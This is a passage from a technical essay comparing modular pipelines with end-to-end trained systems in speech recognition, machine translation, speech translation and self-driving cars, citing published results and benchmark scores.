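log P(c|x) + α log P_lm(c) + β × (number of words in c),

where the second term comes from a language model trained separately on text, and α and β are settings tuned on spare data. The formula adds up evidence from sound and from text much as the classical one does. For their tests on noisy speech, the language model had learned from 220 million phrases, while their speech collections held up to 3 million utterances. Text is much cheaper to collect than transcribed speech, and an end-to-end recogniser can't learn from it directly.

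*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) used one approach for English and Mandarin, without hand-built components for each language. This saves a company a lot of work, which makes the approach attractive even if its error rate is the same as a modular system's.

Chan and colleagues removed CTC's independence assumption with an *attention* model. One network, the listener, turns the sound into a shorter series of numerical descriptions. Another, the speller, outputs one letter at a time. For each letter, it assigns a weight to every point in the series, then uses the weighted average and the previous letters to choose the next one. Chan and colleagues trained both networks together. On Google voice searches, the model had an error rate of 14.1% alone and 10.3% with a language model, compared with 8.0% for Google's conventional system.

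Two years later, an attention model had overtaken the pipeline. In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) trained an improved attention model on 12,500 hours of speech. Its word error rate was 5.6% on voice search, against 6.7% for Google's production system, and 4.1% against 5.0% on dictation. The model started at 9.2% on voice search.外putting word fragments instead of letters, using several attention patterns at once and improving the training methods lowered this to 6.7%, level with the production system. Training the model to minimise the expected number of word errors, the method of *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017), lowered it to 5.8%, and adding a separate language model lowered it to 5.6%.

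This is good evidence for premise 2, since nearly all of the lead over the pipeline came from training the whole network on the final measure. It is less clear that the pipeline lost because its builders had neglected that measure. Hussein, Watanabe and Ali (2021) observe in *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* that the losses of CTC and attention models are only proxies for the word error rate, while hybrids commonly train their acoustic models on close approximations to it. In training on the final measure, Chiu and colleagues were therefore catching up with the older design.

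The new model was also smaller, at 0.4 gigabytes compared with 7.2 for the acoustic model, dictionary and first language model it replaced. Both systems then used the same kind of second stage, an 80-gigabyte language model too large to fit on a phone.

Google wanted a recogniser that ran on phones and transcribed words as people spoke, but an ordinary attention model needs the whole utterance first. Google therefore used the *transducer*, which extends CTC with a network that takes the output so far as its input. A transducer processes the audio from left to right, so it can start transcribing immediately. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that Google put its first streaming end-to-end recogniser on the Pixel 4 phone in 2019. By 2021, the Pixel 6 had a version that outperformed Google's 80-gigabyte cloud system.

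OpenAI's Whisper (2022) was a single network trained on about 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web, more than fifty times as much speech as Chiu and colleagues had. It wrote punctuated text without a separate language model.

### Where the older design won

Outside the largest companies, hybrid systems outperformed end-to-end models for longer. In a comparison by Lüscher and colleagues, the best hybrid had error rates of 2.3% on the clean LibriSpeech test and 5.0% on the harder one, while the best attention model had 2.8% and 9.3%. Both were trained on the same 960 hours of speech and used a neural language model.

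The amount of training speech explains part of the gap. Lüscher and colleagues also trained simpler versions of both systems on 100 hours and on the full 960 hours. With 100 hours, the hybrid had an error rate of 5.8% on the clean test and the attention model 14.7%. With the full set, the rates were 4.4% and 4.8%. Only the hybrids had a language model in this comparison, and lacking one probably hurt the attention models most when they had little speech to learn from. *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018) reports a similar comparison for readings from the *Wall Street Journal*. A system based on hidden Markov models had an error rate of 3.5%, and Deep Speech 2 had 3.6% with 150 times as much training speech.

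Bayerl and Riedhammer (2019), in *A Comparison of Hybrid and End-to-End Models for Syllable Recognition*, used 46 hours of German telephone dialogue about appointments and travel. Their headline error rates, 10.0% for the hybrid and 27.53% for a CTC network, come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly, even though they seem to show a much larger advantage for the hybrid. One task used all 2,825 syllables, and the other used only the 199 most common.

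| Syllable error rate | All 2,825 syllables | 199 most common |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, every syllable equally likely in advance | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, language model using the three previous syllables | 10.0% | 32.9% |
| Best CTC network, no language model | 29.76% | 27.53% |

On the full task, the hybrid beat the CTC network by almost twenty points, but its language model accounts for all of that lead. Without it, the hybrid made about twice as many errors as the CTC network. On the smaller task, about 18% of the syllables in the test were missing from the hybrid's list, its language model helped much less, and the CTC network won. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using a language model when speech data is scarce and people are saying predictable things, but it is little evidence against learning to recognise sounds end to end.

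Hybrids did not keep their advantage on small collections, at least where researchers worked hardest on the problem. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that the best end-to-end system trained on the 300-hour telephone collection had an error rate of 5.4%, compared with 6.6% for the best hybrid. With the same amount of data, Deep Speech had done far worse than hybrids. On LibriSpeech, the best end-to-end systems had reached error rates of 1.8% and 3.7%. A large gain came in 2019 from SpecAugment, which creates extra training examples by hiding parts of the sound. Later gains came from new network designs and untranscribed recordings. For Arabic broadcasts, Hussein and colleagues got an error rate of 12.5% with one end-to-end model, compared with 13.2% for the previous best, a combination of more than 30 systems.

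Better methods reduced the amount of data that joint training needed to outperform modular systems, so someone comparing the two designs in 2014 or even early 2019 could have misjudged how they would develop. But the survey also found that end-to-end models still did poorly for languages with little transcribed speech.

### How long the change took

End-to-end models set a record on the telephone test eight years after CTC appeared in 2006, beat Google's production system after eleven years and reached its phones after thirteen. In 2023, seventeen years after CTC, Prabhavalkar and colleagues wrote that end-to-end models dominated academic debate but that commercial use, at least in part, did not yet reflect this. A reasonable estimate of the lag is therefore eleven to seventeen years, depending on what counts as dominance.

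The result at Google came only two years after the attention model of 2015. This shorter interval may be a better guide for a field that already has the data and computing power, because those were much of what speech researchers had lacked. Neither interval is sure to hold in other fields, and both come from a field with an agreed score and public tests.

### What stayed separate, and what came back

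The network replaced the acoustic model and the pronunciation dictionary. Chiu and colleagues also did without a separate module for text normalisation, which determines, for example, how numbers are written. The language model was harder to remove. Prabhavalkar and colleagues consider it unclear whether keeping it separate from the acoustic model hurts accuracy because the two have separate training objectives, or helps because text-only data is then easy to use.

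An end-to-end recogniser also learns an implicit language model from its transcripts, and this can get in the way. A recogniser trained on voice searches expects people to say the things they search for. To use it for medical dictation, engineers can estimate that expectation, subtract it, and add a language model for medical text:

score = log P(text | sound) − γ₁ log P_search(text) + γ₂ log P_medical(text),

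where γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of each correction. What remains after the subtraction plays the part of the old acoustic model. Engineers are recovering, by arithmetic, a division that the pipeline had from the start.

In *Modular End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Framework for Acoustic-to-word Model*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) divided the network into two parts. The first turns sound into phonemes and the second turns phonemes into words, so the second can learn from text that a program has converted to phonemes. The first part passes on probabilities for all the phonemes instead of a single best guess, which avoids much of the information loss. In use, the two parts work as one network, and they made fewer errors on telephone speech than standard networks that go directly from sound to words. But the researchers kept the first part fixed while they adjusted the second, so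 the system was not fully jointly trained, although the title calls it end-to-end.

Names are another problem, because a particular street or a friend's surname may not appear in a recogniser's training data. On the Pixel 4, a separate mechanism raised the scores of phrases that suited the context, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues call it critical for accuracy on diverse requests. That phone also used an attention model to rescore the transducer's candidates, and the Pixel 6 added a neural language model for rare names. Research on such additions has continued, for example in *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction* (2025). Researchers also still study hybrids. *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025) includes one alongside attention, CTC and transducer models.

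Separate training has also returned in a different form. In July 2025, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers. Nvidia joined a network it had trained on speech to a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on text, then adapted the combination on transcribed speech. The interface between the two parts is learned, as in an end-to-end system, but most of the training happened separately. Reusing a general-purpose language model gets round the old difficulty that a recogniser cannot learn from plain text.

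### Voice agents

A voice agent also has to decide what to say and then say it. Builders can chain a recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, or use one speech-to-speech model. Both designs were in use in 2025. OpenAI's developer guide offered both and recommended the chain to people new to voice agents, since it gives them a transcript and more control over what the agent does. A chain also lets a company add speech to an existing text assistant.

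The clearest measured advantage of the single model is speed, as with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The chain it replaced did not cause all of the earlier delay, since OpenAI reported that the same chain averaged 2.8 seconds, about half as long, when it used GPT-3.5, a smaller language model. Tone of voice is a more basic difference, because the transcript leaves it out and a faster text model would not restore it.

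Reasoning, by contrast, favors a separate model. GPT-Live is a compromise that uses one network for listening and speaking, where timing and tone matter most, and a separate model for harder questions.

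## Machine translation and speech translation

Google began replacing its phrase-based translator with a neural network in September 2016, two years after researchers published the first competitive designs. The equivalent change to its speech recogniser took eleven years from a comparable starting point. In speech translation, which combines the two tasks, pipelines of a recogniser and a translator were still winning evaluations in 2025.

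### Phrase-based translation

From the mid-2000s, most builders used phrase-based systems, which learn from large collections of sentences and their human translations. One pair might be the German "er hat das Buch gelesen" and the English "he has read the book".

1. **Word alignment.** A program works out which words correspond by comparing millions of sentence pairs. "Buch" tends to occur where "book" does, so the program links them.
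2. **Phrase table.** The program collects pairs of word sequences whose words are linked only to each other. "Das Buch" and "the book" qualify. "Hat das" does not, because the matching stretch of English, "has read the", contains a word that belongs to "gelesen". Counting gives each pair a probability.
3. **Reordering model.** This penalises jumps. To write "he has read the book", the system goes from the second German word to the fifth and then back to the third.
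4. **Language model.** As in a classical speech recogniser, this measures how likely the output is as ordinary text.
5. **Tuned weights.** The system searches for the translation *e* of a sentence *f* with the highest total λ₁h₁(e,f) + λ₂h₂(e,f) + …, where each *h* is one model's score and each λ is its weight.

Suppose the models give two candidates these scores, with higher numbers better:

| Candidate | Phrase table | Language model | Reordering |
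|---|---|---|---|
| he has the book read | −2 | −9 | 0 |
| he has read the book | −2 | −5 | −5 |

With equal weights, the totals are −11 and −12, and the system picks the wrong one. If engineers halve the weight on reordering, the second total rises to −9.5 and the system picks the right one. In 2003 Franz Och introduced a method that searches for the weights that give the best final translations on a separate set of sentences. The usual measure of quality was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its word sequences also occur in a human translation.

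Builders of translation pipelines were tuning their components to a shared measure of final translation quality a decade before they switched to neural networks. But this tuning was much more limited than joint training, because it typically changed only a dozen or so weights and left the millions of probabilities in the phrase table unchanged.

### The switch to neural networks

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) trained two networks together on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. One network compressed the source sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the other wrote the translation from them. One such system scored 30.6 BLEU, below the 33.3 of a phrase-based system, but five combined scored 34.8. The best entry in that year's public competition scored 37.0.

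Squeezing a long sentence into a fixed set of numbers loses detail. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) addressed this with an attention mechanism, which let the network draw on different source words as it produced the translation. Chan and colleagues later applied the mechanism to speech. The network learned word alignment, the first stage of the old pipeline, along with everything else. On sentences without unfamiliar words, the best network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6. On all sentences, the network scored 28.5 and the phrase-based system 33.3, because the network's vocabulary included only the 30,000 most common words in each language. Researchers later reduced this problem by splitting rare words into fragments.

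WMT is an annual competition for translation systems. According to Philipp Koehn's textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation* (2017), its only purely neural entry in 2015 was competitive but lost to statistical systems, and neural systems won for almost all language pairs the next year. Edinburgh University's successful 2016 entries also used untranslated text in the target language. The researchers machine-translated this text into the source language and added the resulting pairs to the training data. End-to-end speech recognisers had no equally easy way to use plain text.

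Google described its replacement in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016). The headline figure of 60% fewer translation errors on average is actually the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new one closed. From English to Spanish, for example, raters gave the old system 4.885 out of 6, the new one 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the new system closed 0.543 of a gap of 0.619, or about 88%. The raters saw simple sentences in isolation, which probably made it easier for the system to score close to the humans.

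Wu, Schuster and colleagues also tried training the finished network directly on a measure similar to BLEU. For English to French, this raised its BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the raters' score went from 4.46 to 4.44, compared with 3.87 for the phrase-based system. The network therefore had its whole lead with raters before this step, whereas in Google's speech recogniser, training on the final measure accounted for nearly all of the lead over the pipeline. The translation network's lead more likely came from using the entire source sentence and everything it had translated so far, while the phrase table handled a few words at a time. This supports premise 2, though it points more to information lost between parts than to mismatched measures.

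### What became of the main objection

Koehn and Knowles (2017) showed in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that neural systems needed far more data than phrase-based ones. They trained both on increasingly large portions of an English–Spanish collection. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system moved ahead at around 24 million words, scoring 25.7 to the phrase-based system's 24.7. It also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, where it could produce fluent sentences that had little to do with the source.

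Much of the first weakness came from how the neural systems were configured. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, found that a neural system tuned for small datasets could beat a phrase-based one with far less data than earlier comparisons suggested was needed. As in speech recognition, the results of an early comparison reflected immature methods as well as the design.

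By 2025 a machine could outscore professional translators in a language with relatively little training text. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that raters gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.9 out of 100 for English to Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and the human translation 92.6. For Maasai, Gemini came first with just 9.8, and Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable. But the human translation scored only 9.6, so the rating itself may be at fault. Machine translation also remained weak on specialised terminology.

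### From translators to general language models

Gemini's place at the top reflects a second change: general language models replaced networks built only to translate. Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 systems in 2025, and nearly all the teams that entered had built on a language model. Gemini was in the leading group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. NLLB, an older network built only for translation, came 16th for Icelandic and 18th for Serbian. It was much smaller than the leading models, so its results do not isolate the effect of specialisation.

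Specialized translation systems stayed competitive by starting from general models. Algharb, an entry based on the Chinese model Qwen 3, had only 14 billion weights and won outright from English to Chinese, where Gemini ranked between sixth and eleventh. Twenty-three entrants retrained their base model, while eight only wrote instructions for it. Many then added steps around the model, so their systems again had several parts, though each contained one large network. Sixteen used a language model to correct the translation or reason about it, eleven generated several translations and chose the one most similar to the rest, and nine used a separate program to estimate quality.

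The 2025 results also illustrate a risk of training a system on a score of its final output, since the system improves on whatever that score rewards, which may differ from what human raters value. Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry trained partly on automatic quality scores, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but human raters usually placed it lower. For Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that automatic measures would probably miss if they do not check the target language.

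In its plans for 2026, WMT treated general language models as the normal starting point. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the input would include instructions for translating each text, which a conventional translation network cannot follow. A companion task, described by Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, had teams shrink language models so they could translate with less memory and delay. One track started from Google's Gemma 3, which has 12 billion weights.

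This second change combined different tasks in one network, whereas the first had combined the steps of a single task. It fits premise 1 if that premise means that builders end up with fewer networks. It supports premise 2 less, because developers train general models mainly to predict text and answer requests. Those models translate well largely because they have learned from so much text, and nobody had to train a chain of translation modules on its final output.

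### Translating speech

The conventional speech translator is a pipeline called a *cascade*, in which a recogniser transcribes the speech and a translator then works from the transcript. A *direct* model converts the sound straight into translated text. Researchers were publishing direct models by 2016, the year of Google's switch, so these models have had as long to displace the cascade as text translation models have had since that switch.

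An error in one stage of a pipeline can cause another in the next. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) gives an example using a German sentence about Mogadishu. The first stage wrote the city's name as "UgoDIShu", and the speech synthesiser read it as four separate words because of the odd capitals, making the result unintelligible. A direct model mostly copied the sound of the name, and listeners could understand it. Pipelines also need a transcript, but many languages have no written form, as *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) points out.

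For a time the two designs seemed to perform equally well. In *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*, Bentivogli and colleagues (2021) had professional translators correct the output of both designs, which translated English speech into German, Italian and Spanish. They concluded that the performance gap had closed and that the remaining differences were too subtle for people to tell the systems apart or prefer one.

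The tie did not last at IWSLT, the main public competition, which evaluates spoken-language translation every year. According to *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation*, pipelines were still the best systems for recorded speech in 2022 and 2023, though direct models competed well at translating while someone was still speaking. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) notes that every entry for recorded speech in 2024 was a pipeline. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2024 and 2025 campaigns as wins for pipelines, especially those that joined a strong recogniser to a large language model. This may be partly because the translators used in pipelines improved a great deal after direct models had caught up.

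### Why the pipeline lasted

Direct models learn from recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. A pipeline's recogniser can learn from transcribed speech and its translator from translated text, which are both far more plentiful. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) tested whether the shortage of paired data explains direct models' weaker results by giving both designs the same data and closely matched networks. The direct model did better than the pipeline with the full collection and worse with smaller portions. In *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* (2024), researchers built a large paired collection for 14 Indian languages, and direct models then performed about as well as pipelines for most of them.

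Other comparisons with equal data gave mixed results. In *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022), a direct model beat a pipeline by an average of 3.9 BLEU. The pipeline cut the transcript into caption blocks and translated each one separately, so a badly placed cut could hide words that the translator needed. But in *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation* (2020), Lam, Schamoni and Riezler beat direct models by up to 5.1 BLEU with a pipeline that learned from its final output while its recogniser and translator still exchanged ordinary text. They used translation quality as a signal for retraining the recogniser, and trained the translator on several versions of the recogniser's output so that it would tolerate misspellings.

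Separate parts also let builders adopt a better translator as soon as one appears. Papi and colleagues report an example with OWSM, a speech model that can transcribe or translate. OWSM scored 51.7 out of 100 on one test when it translated English speech itself, but the score was 91.8 when it only transcribed and the language model Aya did the translating. Passing only text between the parts loses less information here than it might in other tasks, because a correct transcript usually contains most of what a translator needs.

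Speech translation therefore counts against premise 1 if that premise is read as a rule without exceptions. But it fits the causal account behind premise 2, because examples of the whole task were scarce while examples of each step were plentiful.

If the pipeline's main strength is good ready-made modules, it should be less competitive in languages where nobody has built them. Tibetan, for which the modules are weak, provides a rough check. *Ti-Audio* (2026) describes a direct model for several Tibetan dialects that outperformed pipelines at translating speech, even though Tibetan has little data of any kind.

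### Whether it still leads

Builders usually make the direct models in recent comparisons by joining a speech network to a language model and training the combination further, as Nvidia did with the speech recogniser Canary-Qwen. Few of these models are single networks trained from scratch on paired speech.

Papi and colleagues compared six of these speech-capable language models with twelve pipelines and four older direct models on 16 test collections. They found that the pipelines were the most reliable overall and that the older direct models did clearly worse. The two best speech-capable models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, often matched or beat the pipelines. Both had learned from speech during their main training, and they tended to do better than models trained on speech only at the end. This is some evidence that deeper joint training helps, though the models differ in many other ways.

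In a closer test, both designs use the same language model. Papi and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni with up to four pipelines that used its text-only relative, Qwen3, as the translator. The table shows automatic quality scores out of 100, with the best pipeline chosen separately for each row.

| Test | Qwen3-Omni | Best pipeline with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 |
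| CoVoST 2, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST 2, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Europarl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Europarl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 |

The single model wins five rows out of seven, even though each row uses the best recogniser for each pipeline. All the margins are under two points, the difference at which people agree with this score about 90% of the time. Five native speakers rated a different set of three systems on only 60 items for each language pair. A pipeline averaged 81.7, Voxtral 80.4 and an older direct model 78.3.

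Each design also does better in certain conditions. With background noise, recognisers sometimes invented words, and the language model behind them could not correct the mistake because it had no access to the sound. Speech-capable models did better in noise. Pipelines were steadier on long recordings and on emotional speech. The result on emotional speech is more surprising, because a transcript leaves out tone of voice. However, the test scored written translations, so hearing the tone would have helped a system only when the tone affected which words were right.

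When a system translates into speech, its output includes tone and rhythm. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compared two pipelines with two end-to-end models. On an automatic measure of naturalness, the end-to-end models scored 4.32 and 3.65 for speech translated from English, and the pipelines scored 2.66 and 2.41. Builders therefore have a stronger reason to unify if they want a natural voice than if they want accurate subtitles.

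Some teams still choose the pipeline. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates while a person is speaking. As reasons for this choice, the team cited the previous year's results and the freedom to choose each component. It also hoped to learn from a strong pipeline which speech and text components to combine later in a single language model that can process speech.

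## Self-driving cars

Builders of self-driving cars have moved towards joint training, even though it is better suited to tasks like subtitling, where builders can tolerate failures they cannot trace. A car that misjudges a pedestrian may kill someone. Builders still disagree about whether to put everything into one network and whether something outside the network should check its decisions.

### The classical stack

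For about two decades, most builders used a pipeline that engineers call the *stack*. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe its usual parts.

| Part | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Records the surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and the car's motion with other instruments | Images, distances and speeds |
| Localisation | Matches these measurements to a stored map | The car's exact position and heading |
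| Perception | Finds and classifies objects, and finds the drivable road | A list of objects with their types, positions and speeds |
| Prediction | Forecasts several seconds of movement for each road user | Likely paths |
| Planning | Chooses a safe and comfortable way through | A *trajectory*, the positions the car should reach and when |
| Control | Follows the trajectory | Commands to the steering, throttle and brakes |

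The stored map is often a high-definition (HD) map, which records details such as lane geometry so that perception has less to work out.

When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, perception typically passes the planner a labelled box around her and leaves out the rest of the scene, as Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. The planner cannot tell whether she is watching the traffic or her phone. Engineers could add a field for the direction of her gaze, but they would soon need others for gestures, pushchairs and loose dogs. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI that nobody can "just enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver".

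Planning rules had a similar problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that engineers could spend years adding rules for rare situations because there are always more of them.

By the 2010s, many self-driving stacks already used neural networks for perception, but engineers still wrote much of the planning code by hand. Builders who left the classical stack could therefore replace hand-written rules with learned behaviour, train the parts jointly, or do both. Much of the evidence is about only one of these two changes.

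### From camera to steering wheel

A single network steered a vehicle long before researchers had good separate modules. Kapse describes ALVINN, built in 1989, which took in a 30 by 32 camera image, an 8 by 32 laser range image and a signal for road brightness. These inputs fed 29 hidden units and then 46 output units, which indicated how sharply to turn. If every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had about 37,000 weights. It could follow roads in simulation and outdoors.

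In 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA trained a much larger network to predict a human driver's steering angle from camera images. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, systems of this kind could handle only fairly simple highway driving. Following a road is also a small part of driving, which requires deciding when to go as well as where to steer. Tesla put a camera-to-controls network into its customers' cars in 2024, thirty-five years after ALVINN. Speech recognition took eleven to seventeen years to make the equivalent change.

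### Training perception to serve the planner

Some designs fall between the stack and the single network, with named modules that engineers train together. The best-known example is UniAD, a research system from Hu, Yang and colleagues' *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because its designers judged perception and prediction by what they contributed to planning.

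UniAD works in four steps.

1. It combines images from several cameras into a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above.
2. A tracking module represents each road user by a *query*, a list of numbers that training can adjust, with one more query for the car itself. A mapping module does the same for lanes, dividers and crossings.
3. A motion module combines these queries and forecasts where everyone will go. An occupancy module forecasts which patches of ground will be taken.
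4. The planner takes the car's own query and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight, and outputs the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds.

Because the modules exchange learned numbers, a planning error can correct perception. In a simplified case, perception passes on one number, the gap *z* to a parked car, and the planner moves sideways by p = 2 − z metres to leave two metres clear. If perception estimates z = 1.0, the car moves over by 1.0 metre. The human driver in the recording moved over by 1.2 metres. With the loss L = (p − 1.2)², the chain rule gives

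∂L/∂z = ∂L/∂p × ∂p/∂z = 2(1.0 − 1.2) × (−1) = 0.4.

The result is positive, so a smaller *z* would lower the loss, and training pushes perception to output a smaller gap. If the planner stays fixed, the loss reaches zero at *z* = 0.8.

That correction is right if the gap really was 0.8 metres. But if it was 1.0 metre and the driver liked more room, the planning loss would train perception to output a false distance to get the steering right. Adding a second loss for perception, (z − 1.0)², limits this by moving the best value of *z* to 0.9, a compromise between accurate perception and human-like steering. Hu and colleagues likewise kept a loss for each of UniAD's earlier tasks. They also trained tracking and mapping alone for six passes through the data before training everything together for twenty, because they found this more stable. Glasmachers also had to train his simulated robot's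 predictor first.

Hu and colleagues tested several versions on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared image features, with a separate output stage for each task | 1.154 m | 0.94% |
| Planner without the other modules | 1.131 m | 0.77% |
| Planner with tracking, mapping and motion | 1.014 m | 0.72% |
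| All five modules | 1.004 m | 0.43% |

The full system, which includes every intermediate task, did better than all the other versions, including the planner-only one, which is the simplest form of end-to-end training. None of the versions is a pipeline with separately trained parts, so the table is better evidence for intermediate labels than for joint training.

Hand-written code may also have contributed to the last drop in collisions. After the network produces a plan, UniAD applies a fixed formula that moves the plan away from areas the occupancy module predicts will be occupied, so only versions with that module can use it. In a separate test, the formula cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, but moved the plan slightly further from the human driver's path.

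*UniTeD* (2026) more directly compares separate and joint training of perception and planning, using a newer network. With the same type of planner, joint training raised a standard driving score by 2.8 points. This supports premise 2, although the gain is modest and was reported by the joint system's developers.

### When simple rules drove better

The nuScenes figures come from an *open-loop* test, in which the program's plans don't change the recorded drive. The test scores how closely each plan matches what the human driver did, or whether the car would have hit something by following it. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car according to the program's plans, so each mistake affects what happens next.

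The difference turned out to matter a great deal. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of real driving. One of them was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead. It sets the car's acceleration to

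a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where *v* is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, *s* the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* a safety margin. Engineers choose *a*, the maximum acceleration, and the exponent δ by hand. Take δ = 4 and a car at half its target speed. If the gap is twice the safety margin, the bracket comes to 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69, so the car uses 69% of its maximum acceleration. If the gap shrinks to the margin itself, the bracket falls to −0.06 and the car begins to brake.

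Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which uses this rule to generate fifteen plans by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates the first four seconds of each plan, assuming other road users keep their present speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

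| Planner | Type | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |

All scores run from 0 to 100. Rule-based planning scored highest in every closed-loop comparison, where the planner drives the car, but did badly in open-loop tests, where it only predicts the human driver's path. PDM-Open predicted that path best, even though it had no information about other vehicles. When it had to drive, its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

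Dauner and colleagues combined PDM-Closed with a learned module and won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. But they let the learned module adjust only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never used for steering. When they let it adjust the whole plan, the closed-loop score in simulations with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

These results count against the view that learned systems always drive better, but they provide little evidence about joint training. The simulator gave every planner perfect information about other road users and a detailed map, so the experiment compared rules with learning inside the same modular design. The learned planners' loss was also poorly matched to the test, because engineers had trained them to predict a human's path and then tested how well they drove. According to premise 2, joint training helps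 because it replaces such indirect measures with the final one, but even an end-to-end driving network may be trained only to copy people.

The test also gave PDM-Closed some advantage. Its scoring function closely resembled nuPlan's, and the simulated traffic in the reactive test followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which PDM-Closed also uses. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a version of the simulator with more realistic traffic, in which the scores of both rule-based planners and a hybrid fell. PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes.

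Learned planners have since roughly caught up with PDM-Closed. *FlowDrive* (2025) reports a score of 82.4 with reacting traffic for Diffusion Planner, the best-known planner trained purely on human driving, and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. *CaRL* (2025) reports a learned planner that beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic, with scores of 93.1 and 93.9. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for the results of its own driving in simulation. A later table by Andreas Look, whose experiment is described below, lists CaRL at 90.6 and 91.3, just behind PDM-Closed. On either set of figures, reinforcement learning closed most of the gap between planners that imitate human driving and PDM-Closed.

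Harder tests are also biased by how their scenes are chosen. Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed by 76 to 65 on one collection of difficult scenes with replayed traffic, but its creators chose scenes that PDM-Closed handled badly. *RAD-LAD* (2026) makes the same point about such benchmarks in general, yet still finds that many learned planners struggle to match the reliability of rules. *Mosaic* (2026) describes the most effective planners on nuPlan as hybrids of rules and learning.

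### Replacing the planner in a jointly trained system

Real cars do not receive perfect information about traffic. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested whether hand-written planners can cope with the errors of learned perception. It kept UniAD's trained perception and prediction modules fixed and replaced the learned planner with sixteen planners built from textbook methods. Each combined a method for finding a path with a method for choosing speed and small deviations along it. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that generates realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and adds cars that stand still, approach, cross or steer straight at the test vehicle.

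Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, a gain of 9.7 points (standard error 1.4). UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner did so in 13. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. The textbook planner had no advantage when another car deliberately steered at the vehicle.

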